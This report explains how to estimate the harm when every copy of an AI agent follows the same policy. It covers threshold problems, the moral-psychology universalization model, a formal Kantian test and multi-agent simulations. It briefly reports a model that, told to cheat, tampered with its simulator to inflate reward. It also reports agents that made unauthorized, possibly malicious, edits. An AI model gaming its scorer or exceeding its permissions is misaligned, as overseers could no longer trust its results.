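# Estimating what happens if every copy of an AI agent acts alike: simulation, mean-field models and side-effect penalties

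## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as searching a database, filling in a form, editing a file or sending an email. Once a company releases an agent, thousands or millions of copies may be running at once, each doing a different task for a different user. Some actions are harmless when one copy takes them but do a lot of harm when every copy does. Estimating the effects of universal adoption means predicting what would happen if every copy acted on the same rule, so that a developer, or the agent itself, can consider this when judging a single copy's actions.

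In May 2026 the Wikidata Query Service, a free tool for searching the structured data that supports Wikipedia, had a partial outage. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, thinks OpenAI's agents may have caused it. The agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries. Nobody would have noticed a single query, because the service exists to answer them. But the case is an imperfect example of harm caused by scale. Wikimedia says only that the link is possible, and the agents also made unauthorized edits, some of them potentially malicious, which would have been wrong at any scale.

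Government offices are a better example because the sender is usually entitled to make the request. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent surges in demand on public services in 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI use. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute most of a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload to AI-generated claims. One more claim adds a little work for a court, but many public services run close to capacity, so enough extra claims cause backlogs and missed deadlines for everyone. Schmitz and colleagues do not say that AI caused the surges, some of which began before the release of ChatGPT. In almost every case, a language model wrote the text and a person handled the rest of the procedure by hand.

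Crowds of people could always overload a court or a server, but agents differ from crowds in two ways. First, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that many institutions rely on large-scale action normally taking time, money or labor, and that AI removes much of that friction. Second, many agents run on the same underlying language model, so a flaw in a popular model reaches every agent built on it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, adds that agents' actions are often more correlated than the human actions they replace. In March 2026, two months before the Wikidata outage, that study still described large-scale structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical.

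### What a test on one agent leaves out

Developers train many agents by giving them a numerical score for doing their task. A score that covers only one aspect of the world can amount to indifference about the others, as Dario Amodei and colleagues observed in a passage that *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) quotes. A side-effect penalty partly remedies this by lowering the score whenever the agent changes the world in ways its task did not require. For example, the penalty gives a cleaning robot a reason to go around a vase rather than knock it over.

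Computing such a penalty means comparing a world in which the agent acts with one in which it does not, while holding everyone else fixed. Holding everyone else fixed is a sensible way to isolate what this agent brought about, but it is also why the penalty fails when every copy of the agent acts alike.

Suppose a query service can handle 1,000 agent queries a minute on top of its ordinary human readers, and stops working for everybody at the 1,001st. Five thousand copies of an agent each want to send one query a minute. If a developer computes the penalty for one copy on the assumption that the others send nothing, the penalty is zero, because the service answers the query and nothing else changes. If the developer assumes that the other 4,999 copies do send their queries, the penalty is again zero, because the service is down whether or not the last copy joins in. The single copy makes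 a difference only if exactly 1,000 others are querying, and then it is penalized for the whole outage. Better information about what the other copies are doing does not fix this, because the calculation still compares worlds that differ by one query.

Research on side effects was slow to take up the problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied single agents, and listed settings with several agents among its open questions. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) then addressed the problem, using the example of warehouse robots whose plans cause few or no side effects when carried out alone but do cause them when carried out together. Those robots are a known team with one employer, whereas copies of a commercial agent have different users and no shared task, and no one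 may be monitoring all of them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warned that harms from agents may be delayed and diffuse, and that dependencies between many deployed agents can create risks that do not exist for one agent alone. In the invented example, an inspector who read one copy's complete log would find a single successful query.

### A lake with five boats

A small example with exact rules makes the terms easier to define. It comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to test how language models manage a shared resource (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024).

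Five boats fish in one lake, and an AI agent decides for each of them. The lake can hold at most 100 tons of fish and starts full. At the beginning of each month every agent chooses, privately and at the same time as the others, how many whole tons to catch, up to everything in the lake. The catches then take place and become public, and the agents may talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double in number, but never beyond 100 tons. If h(t) is the stock in tons at the start of month t and c(t) is the total catch of all five boats that month, then

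h(t+1) = min(100, 2 × (h(t) − c(t))).

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good and nobody can catch anything afterwards. A full run lasts 12 months.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI agent, and N is the number of instances. If the same agent steers all five boats, N is 5. The *state* is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough to work out what can happen next. For the lake, it is the month and the tons of fish left. An instance's *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. "Catch a tenth of the fish in the lake" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin, and catch 5 tons on heads and nothing on tails."

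*Reward* is the score an instance receives at each step. In GovSim, it is the number of tons the instance's own boat caught that month. The *horizon* is how far ahead one adds up the consequences. It matters because, with a horizon of one month, a fleet gets the most reward by emptying the lake.

*Universal adoption* is the hypothetical case in which all N instances follow the policy being judged. The *baseline world* is the hypothetical case it is compared with. This could be a world in which no instance acts, or one in which the boats go on fishing as they did last year. A policy that looks harmful compared with an untouched lake may look harmless compared with an overfished one, so anyone who reports the harm of universal adoption has to say which baseline they used.

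Universal adoption of a policy means that every copy follows the same rule, but the copies may still act differently. In the invented query service, if each of the 5,000 copies independently has a one-in-ten chance of sending a query each minute, about 500 queries arrive per minute, well under the limit of 1,000. The service keeps running, although it would fail if every copy sent a query in the same minute. A policy can also depend on the state, so a boat with an empty hold and a boat with a full one can act differently under the same rule.

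### Three ways for harm to grow with numbers

Whether we need to consider universal adoption depends on how harm grows with the number of parties who act. The notation for this comes from a moral psychology paper, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), which studied when people reason from the question "What if everybody did that?" U(n) is total welfare when n parties take the action, and the paper distinguishes three shapes that U(n) can have.

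Overfishing is a *threshold problem*. If one fisherman uses a new hook that catches more fish, that fisherman is better off and nobody is worse off, but if many use it, the fishery collapses and everyone loses. U(n) falls only within some middle range of n, which Levine and colleagues call the *harm threshold*. This range can span several values of n because a fish stock may thin out over several extra hooks before it fails.

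Littering is an *aggregation problem*. Each wrapper makes things worse by about the same amount, so U(n) falls steadily from the first wrapper to the last.

Choosing a side of the road is a *coordination problem*, meaning that welfare is highest when everybody does the same thing, whatever it is. If n drivers keep to the left in a country that drives on the right, welfare U(n) is high when n is zero, drops as soon as n is one, and is high again when every driver keeps to the left.

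A test on a single party compares U(1) with U(0). It correctly detects harm from the litterer and from the lone driver on the left, since U(1) is lower than U(0) in both cases. The difference may be tiny for litter, but it has the right sign, and a developer who knows the harm of one wrapper can multiply it by the number of wrappers. In a threshold problem, U(1) is at least as high as U(0), so the test shows either no harm or a small improvement, and multiplying that by N only makes the error larger.

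The invented query service shows how large the error can get. Let the service be worth 10,000 units of welfare a minute to its human readers, and let each query it answers for an agent be worth 1. Then U(0) is 10,000 and U(1) is 10,001. U(n) climbs to 11,000 when 1,000 copies send queries, drops to zero with the next copy, and stays there. The total effect of all 5,000 copies is the sum of the steps from each number of copies to the next:

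U(5,000) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(5,000) − U(4,999)].

The first 1,000 steps add 1 each. The next step subtracts 11,000, and the remaining 3,999 add nothing, for a total loss of 10,000. A developer who measures only the first step and multiplies it by 5,000 predicts a gain of 5,000. The same shortcut is accurate for litter, because all the steps are about equal.

Comparing U(N) with U(0) corrects the mistake, but it should supplement the one-party test, not replace it. If every driver moved to the left, traffic would flow as well as before, so a driver who does it alone today would pass a test that considers only universal adoption.

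U(n) also leaves out time, so it can't show whether a resource recovers after overuse stops. In a ticket about heavy scraping on its query service, Wikimedia recorded that the rate of failed queries returned to normal once engineers had blocked the scraper. A lake with less than 5 tons of fish does not recover when fishing stops. A welfare total for a single month would hide this difference, so for the lake one has to follow the state month by month up to the horizon.

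### What has to be estimated

The examples so far gave the numbers, but a developer with a real agent would have to find them. The first is how many copies would take the action if the policy allowed it. N is only an upper limit on this number, because most copies will never have an occasion to fish, sue, or query a particular database. The developer would then have to estimate what happens when that many copies act, either as a single value of U(n) or as a whole sequence of states. This is hard outside a simulation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* grants that designing agents to avoid side effects can work in controlled settings, but holds that it is much harder in open social ones, where other people and institutions respond.

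Any such estimate will be somewhat wrong, and near a harm threshold a small error can reverse the conclusion. If the developer of the invented agent expects 950 queries a minute and could be off by a tenth, the true number may be 1,045, and welfare may be zero instead of the forecast 10,950 units. So the developer needs to know how far to trust the estimate. The developer also has to decide how the result should count in the reward of one instance, which did not cause the whole harm and in most cases could not have prevented it by holding back.

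## Counting who would act: the universalization model from moral psychology

A developer who knows N still has to find out how many copies would act. The same problem arises in ordinary moral arguments. Someone who objects to picking flowers in a public park may ask "What if everybody did that?", but most visitors don't want to pick flowers, so it is unclear how many pickers to imagine. Levine and colleagues, whose U(n) curves distinguish overfishing from littering, proposed an answer in the form of a formula and tested it on adults and children.

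### The dentist objection

Taken literally, the test "What if everybody did that?" rules out almost every occupation. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food and society would collapse, so by this test it is wrong for even one person to become a dentist.

Levine and colleagues reply that people universalize the freedom to act rather than the act itself, asking something closer to "What if everyone felt free to do that?" Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and society survives because most people don't want to.

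The *interested parties* are the people who would take the action if they felt free to, and n_i is their number. Suppose a fishery can sustain up to seven people using a powerful new hook. If only three want to use it, everyone can be allowed to and the fish will survive. If ten want to use it, allowing everyone to would destroy the fishery, so on this view it is wrong for any of the ten to use it. It is still wrong for one of them to use it if the other nine have decided not to, even though one hook would do no harm.

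### The formula

The model compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, everyone feels bound not to act, nobody does, and welfare is U(0). In the other, everyone feels free, all the interested parties act, and welfare is U(n_i). The formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n_i)) + β)).

P(acceptable) is the probability that a person judges one individual's action morally acceptable, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. U(0) − U(n_i) is the welfare lost if everyone feels free to act. The parameter τ sets how strongly that loss affects the judgment. At τ = 0 people ignore the loss, and at a high τ even a small loss decides the judgment. The parameter β is a bias that determines the judgment when the loss is zero. In that case, people split evenly if β = 0, and most accept the action if β is negative.

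In the fishery example, welfare is 1 while the fish survive and 0 after a collapse, if we ignore the small gain to those who use the hook. We use invented values of τ = 4 and β = −2. With three interested parties, U(0) and U(3) are both 1, so the exponent is 4 × 0 − 2 = −2 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.14), or about 0.88. With ten, U(10) is 0, so the exponent is 4 × 1 − 2 = 2 and the probability is 1/(1 + 7.39), or about 0.12. With twenty, the probability is still about 0.12 because U(20) is also 0.

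A developer only needs to compare U(0) with U(n_i) to find out whether universal adoption does harm. The rest of the formula describes how people respond to that comparison, and experiments have to test whether they respond to it at all.

### Four rival explanations

Simpler theories could also explain why someone condemns the use of the hook, and Levine and colleagues wrote down four of them.

An *outcome-based* judge considers what one more actor would change. The formula is the same except that U(n_a) − U(n_a + 1) replaces U(0) − U(n_i), where n_a is the number of people actually acting. A *pessimistic* outcome-based judge assumes that every interested party will eventually act, so uses U(n_i) − U(n_i + 1). Both calculations compare worlds that differ by a single actor, as the two penalty calculations for the invented query agent did.

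A *rule-based* judge accepts the action with a fixed probability p if no rule forbids it, and with probability 1 − p if a rule does. A *norm-based* judge becomes less accepting as the share of people who consider the action wrong grows.

| Model | What the judgment depends on | Prediction as n_i grows |
|---|---|---|
| Universalization | U(0) against U(n_i) | Acceptance drops at the harm threshold and stays low |
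| Outcome-based | U(n_a) against U(n_a + 1) | No change |
| Pessimistic outcome-based | U(n_i) against U(n_i + 1) | Acceptance drops inside the harm threshold and recovers beyond it |
| Rule-based | Whether a rule forbids the action | No change |
| Norm-based | Share of people who think the action wrong | No change, unless people take abstaining as a sign of disapproval; the harm threshold is irrelevant |

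### The fishing experiments

Levine and colleagues first tested whether people find universalization convincing. In study 1, 150 participants read twelve short stories about wrongdoing and marked which of four explanations were good. For threshold problems, such as taking more fish than a lake can sustain, 77% of responses endorsed the universalization explanation, that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it. Endorsement of the other explanations was 20% for harm to someone, 32% for unfairness, and 9% for the failure to help more people. But 52% of responses also endorsed universalization for plain cases of harm, such as hitting a person.

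People can easily agree with an explanation, so study 2a tested whether their judgments change with n_i. Twenty vacationers are fishing in a lake when a new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use it. In the low-interest version, none of the others wants the hook. In the high-interest version, all 19 others want it but have decided against using it because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it.

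John's action was acceptable to 76% of participants in the low-interest version and 44% in the high-interest version. Stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results. The outcome-based and rule-based models cannot explain the gap, because John's hook is harmless and permitted in both versions. The pessimistic model cannot explain it either. If all 19 others were going to use the hook, the fish would be lost whatever John did, so acceptance should have been as high as when nobody else was interested.

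Study 2a doesn't rule out the norm-based model, because participants could have read 19 people's restraint as a sign that using the hook is wrong. Study 2b therefore kept the restraint the same and changed only whether widespread use of the hook would deplete the lake. In both versions, the other vacationers would be interested but are personally committed to traditional fishing, and they don't know about any limit. 51% of participants accepted John's action when the fish would collapse if more than five people used the hook, compared with 93% when any number of people could use it safely. Participants who considered only how many people disapprove would have given the same answer in both versions.

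#### Whose welfare counts

If everyone used the hook, John would lose his own catch along with everyone else's. People might therefore condemn him because universal use would defeat his own purpose, an interpretation some Kantian philosophers favor. Study 3 gave John a tour boat to separate his interests from the fishermen's. A new motor oil raises his profits however many people use it, but the fish die if too many fishermen also use it.

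A separate group of participants confirmed that the story worked as intended. Only 14% thought the fishermen would be no worse off if everyone used the oil, while 88% thought John would be no worse off. Among the main participants, about 71% accepted John's use of the oil when the fishermen had no interest in it, compared with about 42% when they did. U(n) should therefore include everyone the practice affects. If AI agents query a database, for example, it should include the database's human readers as well as the agents' users.

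#### Testing the shape of the curve

In study 4a, each participant judged the same story six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. For some participants, the fish began to suffer at four hooks and were gone at seven. For others, these numbers were 10 and 13. Acceptance fell fastest where n_i crossed each group's threshold, as the formula predicts.

Levine and colleagues then asked new participants how much better or worse things would go with various numbers of hooks. In their ratings, U(n) sloped gently downward on both sides of the stated threshold, perhaps because they weren't sure exactly where the damage would begin. Using these ratings in the formula instead of an idealized step improved its fit to the judgments from study 4a. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit on which lower is better, fell from 621 to 609. The change added no parameters, and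 the same values of τ and β were used for both groups.

Study 5 tested children aged 4 to 11 with simpler stories. In one, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that the local kids like to walk on. Either nobody else wants a rock, or all the kids do but leave the rocks alone to keep the path whole. Among 185 first answers, children were more likely to say "okay" when nobody else wanted a rock, and the effect did not change detectably with age. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that this kind of reasoning appears only in adults, usually after philosophical training. The effect was small, though. Of the children who heard both stories, 79% gave the same answer to each, 14% switched in the direction the model predicts and 6% switched the other way.

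### How many people judge this way

Each adult in study 4a answered six times, so we can see who changed their mind as n_i grew. Of these adults, 55% accepted John's action every time, 18% rejected it every time, and only 27% varied their answers. The AIC comparison used only that 27%, so it shows that the formula describes people who respond to n_i, but not whether it describes the rest. Some of those who always rejected the action may have been judging by outcomes. When asked directly about welfare, 14.6% of participants thought that even one hook would make things worse.

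The exclusions also limit what we can conclude from the percentages. Levine and colleagues dropped 39% of participants from study 2a, 42% from study 2b and half from study 4a for failing control questions. Some of these questions checked whether participants accepted that nobody else would use the hook. Excluding people who didn't was reasonable for telling the models apart, because someone who expects others to copy John can condemn him because of the outcome they expect. But it leaves a sample of people willing to accept an unusual premise. The 27% in study 4a is about 95 of the 350 people who remained from the original 700, and nobody knows how the 350 who were excluded would have answered had they accepted the premise.

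Later writers sometimes omit these qualifications. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025), an economics paper, cites the work as evidence that universalization is a "robust feature of human moral judgment." The average effect is robust in that it recurred across several stories, but the original authors wrote that they were not claiming universalization is the dominant way people judge.

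People differ on other tasks too. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), Le Pargneux reviews an experiment on whether someone may alter a neighbor's property without permission in return for a large payment. About a third of participants always followed the rule against it, a third always considered what the neighbor would agree to, and a third switched between the two. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) suggest that people vary because working out what everyone would agree to takes effort, so they use easier substitutes such as rules and estimates of consequences.

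A developer who compares U(0) with U(n_i) can't defend the choice by saying that people judge this way, because only some people do, and only on some problems. The better defense is that the comparison detects a kind of harm that a test on one copy misses.

### When people have to imagine the outcome themselves

In the fishing stories, participants learned how many people were interested and when the fish population would collapse, but in everyday life people have to work out both. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (2023), showed participants 39 animated scenes in which eight characters line up to fetch water and one leaves the line to go straight to the water. Some scenes have plenty of water within easy reach, while others have a single well at the end of a narrow path. One group rated how acceptable the line-cutting was, and another estimated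 how things would go if everyone felt free to leave the line.

The researchers made their own estimate by simulating all eight characters leaving the line. At each time step, every character plans the shortest route to its goal, treating the others as fixed obstacles, and moves one square. The characters move in their original line order, so no two can enter the same square. Their choices are slightly random because fully predictable characters sometimes blocked each other forever. The researchers averaged five runs per scene and compared the total time taken with the time needed if everyone stayed in line.

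The simulation agreed well with participants' own estimates, with a correlation of 0.84. It also helped predict their moral ratings. Kwon and colleagues modeled the ratings using measures of what the lone line-cutter actually caused, such as the change in total waiting time and the number of places others lost. Adding the simulated result lowered the model's AIC from 326 to 314. In one scene with a narrow path, the line-cutter raised total welfare, but participants still judged the action wrong. If everyone had rushed for the well, they would have jammed the path.

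In separate analyses of each participant, universalization was a significant predictor for 64%, more than double the 27% in the fishing study. The two figures measure different things, since a participant in the fishing study counted only if they changed a yes-or-no answer, while in the line study a statistical link across 39 ratings was enough. The simulated crowds probably collide too often, because real people anticipate each other and step aside. The participants' estimates also shifted with how well things had gone for the one person who cut in, so they weren't pure forecasts.

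### Everyone in the same situation

Line-cutting also raises the question of who counts as "everyone". A customer who drops a spoon at a deli can usually ask for another without lining up again, even though the place would be chaotic if all customers went straight to the counter. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, collected judgments on 25 cases of line-cutting at a deli, a bathroom and an airport, and kept the answers of 301 of their 407 participants. Participants also rated who would gain or lose, and how people would fare if everyone "who was in this situation" cut in line. Of all the ratings, the last correlated most strongly with whether participants found the line-cutting acceptable.

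The wording handles the spoon case in the same way that counting interested parties handles the dentist case. Few customers drop a spoon, so letting all of them skip the line delays the others very little. *What if everybody did that?*, an early abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, also defined universalization over people who are "similarly situated" to the person acting.

But someone has to decide which features of a situation count. If John uses the hook on July 17, the principle behind his action might be that anyone may use the hook, that anyone may use it on July 17, or that anyone named John may use it. A narrower principle covers fewer people, so it passes the test more easily. Levine and colleagues raised this problem and left it open.

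### Testing Kant's universal law by proof

Kant held that one should act only on a principle that one could at the same time will to be a universal law, a test that does not use U(n). *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns this test into a formal logic in which a computer could, in principle, check an action by looking for a contradiction instead of estimating welfare.

The logic takes as input a *maxim*, a statement of the form "I will do this action for this purpose." It converts the maxim into a universal law under which everyone who has the purpose performs the action. It then assumes that the agent wills both the maxim and the universal law. If this leads to a contradiction, the action is impermissible for that purpose. Otherwise, it is permissible.

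In Olson's main example, Karli wants travel money from Jan and plans to get it by falsely promising to pay it back. The proof needs three background facts: at least one other person wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other party believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Under the universal law, the other person who wants travel money makes a false promise, so nobody believes such promises and Karli's can't bring in money. But acting on her maxim means treating the promise as a way to get money. She would have to will both that the promise works and that it doesn't, so the maxim fails. Similar proofs rule out murdering a rival for a job and refusing ever to help anyone so as to have more free time.

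Unlike the fishing model, the logic takes the purpose of an action into account, so it can permit a surgeon to cut a patient and forbid a murderer to make the same cut. It also needs no welfare estimates. However, it has no harm threshold. In the proof about Karli, a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises, whereas in reality people still trust promises even though many are false. Olson acknowledges that the logic cannot yet express words like "few" and "most," which are needed to describe a threshold problem.

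The tour boat case shows another difference. John's new motor oil would still raise his profits if everyone used it, so his plan would pass a test for whether universal use defeats its purpose, even though the fishermen would lose their fish. Participants in study 3 did object. The logic also has trouble with the dentist case, because its verdict depends on the wording of the maxim. "I will become a dentist in order to care for people's teeth" applies only to those who want to care for teeth, while "I will become a dentist in order to earn a living" would apply to nearly everyone. The logic takes maxims as given, which Olson calls a serious limitation.

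### From interested parties to policies

An AI agent's policy partly solves the problem of wording, because it already specifies when the agent acts and what it does. Levine and colleagues wrote their formula for people, so the version for AI agents that follows is this report's adaptation.

Let p be the chance that, in the period that matters, an instance meets a situation that triggers the action. If all N instances follow the policy, the number that act is roughly

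n_i ≈ N × p.

If the policy acts only some of the time in a given situation, p is the chance of meeting each situation s, multiplied by the chance that the policy then acts, added up over all situations:

p = Σ P(s) × π(act | s).

In the invented query service from earlier, 5,000 copies of the agent share a limit of 1,000 agent queries a minute. Under one policy, a copy queries the service only when its user needs a figure it can't find elsewhere, which happens to 4% of copies in a given minute. Then n_i is 200, and welfare is 10,200 units, slightly above the 10,000 when no copy sends a query. Under another policy, a copy checks every answer against the service, and 30% of copies do so in a given minute. Then n_i is 1,500, which is over the limit, and the service fails.

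The average number of queries is not always enough to estimate average welfare. If p is 19% and the copies act independently, they send 950 queries a minute on average, but chance alone takes the total past 1,000 in about 3.5% of minutes, or two minutes in every hour. Average welfare is then about 10,600, whereas putting the average number of queries into U(n) gives 10,950. The result is worse if a news alert makes every copy send a query in 4% of minutes and no copy sends one in the rest. The average is only 200 queries a minute, but the service fails in every minute with an alert, and average welfare falls to 9,600, below what it would be without any agents.

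The count should also cover the whole policy, not one trigger at a time. Suppose eight kinds of user request each lead to 500 queries a minute. A developer who checked them separately would pass all eight, because 500 is well under the limit, but together they produce 4,000. John's narrow principle has the same problem, since a rule that only people named John may use the hook looks safe, but if every other name gets its own rule, everyone may use it.

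The dentist objection now has a direct answer. "Become a dentist if you want to" is a policy that leads to action only when someone wants to be a dentist, so everyone can follow it while very few people become dentists. The same applies to an agent that books dental appointments. Suppose a million copies follow the policy of booking when the user asks, and one user in 2,000 asks on a given day. The copies make 500 bookings, which the region's clinics can handle if they have 2,000 free appointments a day in total. They would be overwhelmed if every copy booked an appointment that day. They also could not handle a policy of holding five appointments while each user decides, because the same 500 requests would tie up 2,500 appointments.

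The case for counting who would act is stronger for copies of an agent than for John. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) include universalization among the shortcuts an AI system could use when it can't negotiate with everyone its decision affects, and say it has shown promise for AI agents that share a resource. They note that the shortcut assumes everyone would follow the same policy. That assumption is false for John, who knows the others will leave the hook alone, but it is nearly true for copies of one agent, because a developer who releases a policy to all N instances changes what all of them do. The actual effect of that decision is the difference between U(n_i) and U(0), so even someone who cares only about outcomes has grounds to object to releasing a harmful policy. The 55% who always accepted John's hook were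 judging a man who would act alone, so their answers are no reason to think they would accept such a release.

p is still hard to find, though a developer might estimate it from usage data. With people, n_i depends on what they would do if they felt free to act, and a fisherman may want to use the hook but hold back. With copies of an agent, the policy determines what each copy does, but users decide what to ask for, and they may ask for more once asking is easy. If booking through an agent takes no effort, people who would have put off a check-up may decide to get one, and the share who ask on a given day could rise from one in 2,000 to one in 400. The same million copies would then try to make 2,500 bookings a day for 2,000 appointments, even though the policy had not changed.

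## Giving every simulated agent the same policy

Multiplying N by p gives a rough count of the copies that would act. A developer can estimate the effect of those actions with a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and every agent's actions. Every simulated agent follows the policy under test, and the program computes their combined effect.

### The procedure

1. Choose a simulator and a horizon.
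2. Load N copies of π, one for each instance.
3. Draw a starting state, including what each instance's user wants, and the random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes all of a program's random choices, so the same seed always reproduces the same run.
4. Run all N copies together until the horizon. One such run is a *rollout*.
5. Record the outcome, such as total welfare.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and average the outcomes.
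7. Do the same for the baseline world, and subtract its average outcome from the average for π.

Let G(π₁, …, π_N) be the outcome of a rollout in which instance 1 follows policy π₁, instance 2 follows π₂, and so on. Let b be the policy that instances follow in the baseline world, and let E[…] mean the average over starting states and seeds. The effect of "I adopt π" is

D₁(π) = E[G(π, b, …, b)] − E[G(b, b, …, b)],

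and the effect of "all adopt π" is

D_N(π) = E[G(π, π, …, π)] − E[G(b, b, …, b)].

A test on one agent estimates D₁. To estimate D_N, the developer changes only the policies of the other N − 1 agents. Using the same starting states and environment seeds for both worlds helps, because otherwise a storm might ruin the fishing in only one of them, and the difference between them would partly reflect the storm.

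### The lake by hand

Suppose each of the five boats on the lake normally takes 8 tons of fish a month, and a boat following the policy under test takes 15 tons, or whatever is left if the lake holds too little. As before, the lake starts full at 100 tons, and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit.

With one adopter, the boats catch 15 + 4 × 8 = 47 tons. The remaining 53 would double to 106, so the lake refills to 100, and every later month is the same. With two adopters, the boats catch 54 tons a month. That leaves 46 tons after the first month, which double to 92, then 38 after the second, which double to 76, then 22 after the third, which double to 44. Those 44 tons are less than the usual catch, so the boats empty the lake in month four. With five adopters, the boats catch 75 tons in the first month, the remaining 25 double to 50, and the boats take all of it in month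 two.

| Boats using the policy | Tons wanted each month | Stock at the start of each month | Lake empty in | Total catch in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 throughout | never | 480 |
| 1 | 47 | 100 throughout | never | 564 |
| 2 | 54 | 100, 92, 76, 44 | month 4 | 206 |
| 3 | 61 | 100, 78, 34 | month 3 | 156 |
| 4 | 68 | 100, 64 | month 2 | 132 |
| 5 | 75 | 100, 50 | month 2 | 125 |

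If the outcome is the total catch, D₁ is 564 − 480, a gain of 84 tons, and D₅ is 125 − 480, a loss of 355 tons. A developer who tested one boat and multiplied by five would forecast a gain of 420 tons. The forecast would be wrong because a full lake can lose at most 50 tons a month and still refill. The usual catch is 40 tons a month and each adopter adds 7, so two adopters raise it to 54 tons, which is over the limit.

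The horizon matters as much as the number of adopters. After three months, five adopters have caught 125 tons and the baseline fleet 120, so universal adoption would look like a success in a three-month simulation. With two adopters, the overfishing fleet stays ahead through month five, when it has caught 206 tons to the baseline's 200. A developer who can't run long rollouts should at least record the state of the lake at the end as well as the catch, since an empty lake is visible long before the baseline's total catch pulls ahead.

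### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built this substitution into a set of standard tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Melting Pot is a collection of simulated games for two to sixteen players, which are agents that learn by trial and error to earn reward. The motivating example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a few of those on the road or most of the traffic. Leibo and colleagues wanted such a fleet to do well in varied situations, cope with unfamiliar drivers, and pass the test "what if everyone behaved like that?" They cited the moral psychology experiments on universalization for this test.

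For each game with N seats, N agents are trained together, one per seat. In ordinary self-play, these agents play with each other, so each seat can hold a different policy, written (π₁, …, π_N). In *universalization mode*, the tester draws one policy π at random from the trained group and puts a copy in every seat, written (π, …, π).

Self-play and universalization mode can give very different scores. In the game Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to feed two cycles of chemical reactions and must keep both running. Agents trained with OPRE, a learning method designed for several players, did well in self-play and in the other tests but scored low in universalization mode. Leibo and colleagues concluded that some agents had learned specialized roles that relied on others behaving in a particular way. For example, an agent that tends only one cycle is a useful teammate, but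 a team of its copies would leave the other cycle unattended.

How much that low score matters depends on what the developer releases. Self-play is the right test if the whole trained team is released together, with one agent in each role, but the developer needs universalization mode if it picks the best agent and makes a million copies.

The score also has two gaps as a measure of harm. First, it averages the players' rewards, and in universalization mode every player is a copy, so it leaves out harm to anyone else, such as the people whose fish are killed by the tour boat's motor oil. Second, it doesn't use a baseline world. Leibo and colleagues scaled it so that 0 usually corresponded to an agent acting at random and 1 to an agent trained on that particular test. Step 7 adds to their method by subtracting the outcome of a baseline world.

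### Later evaluations

Many later evaluations place an agent among unfamiliar agents instead. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to over 50 games and sorted test scenarios by whether the tested agents outnumber the unfamiliar ones. Its sampling lets one agent fill several player positions, but with eight trained agents and eight positions, the same agent would fill all of them only about once in two million draws. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied the test with unfamiliar partners to agents built on language models. One score in *CoopEval* (2026) is a model's average payoff in a population with equal shares of every tested model. A model could do well on all of these evaluations and still do badly in a population made up entirely of its own copies.

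*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) came much closer to simulating universal adoption. A language model writes a program, ten agents all run it for 1,000 steps, and the model receives the average result over five seeds and revises the program. Leibo and colleagues had pointed out that universalization could become part of training because it needs no outside players, and Gallego's loop uses it in much that way.

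Gallego's results also suggest recording more than total reward. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. Total reward is equally low whether too few or too many agents clean, so it doesn't show which way to correct the program. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also given measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward and how late in the run they were still collecting it, its programs earned 2.75 units of reward per step instead of 1.79. In a separate test, Gallego told a model to cheat, and it found five ways to tamper with the simulator. Some raised the reward up to 59-fold while also improving the other measures. A policy under test should therefore be unable to alter the program that scores it.

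In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of up to 256 agents. They had a model generate hundreds of strategies, half from prompts that favored the group and half from selfish prompts, and formed the groups from these strategies. All the agents in a group come from one model but follow different policies. This setup suits a developer whose users give the same agent very different instructions.

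### What the copies share

A deterministic policy involves no chance, so its copies always do the same thing when they receive the same input. They can't take turns, even if all of them would benefit.

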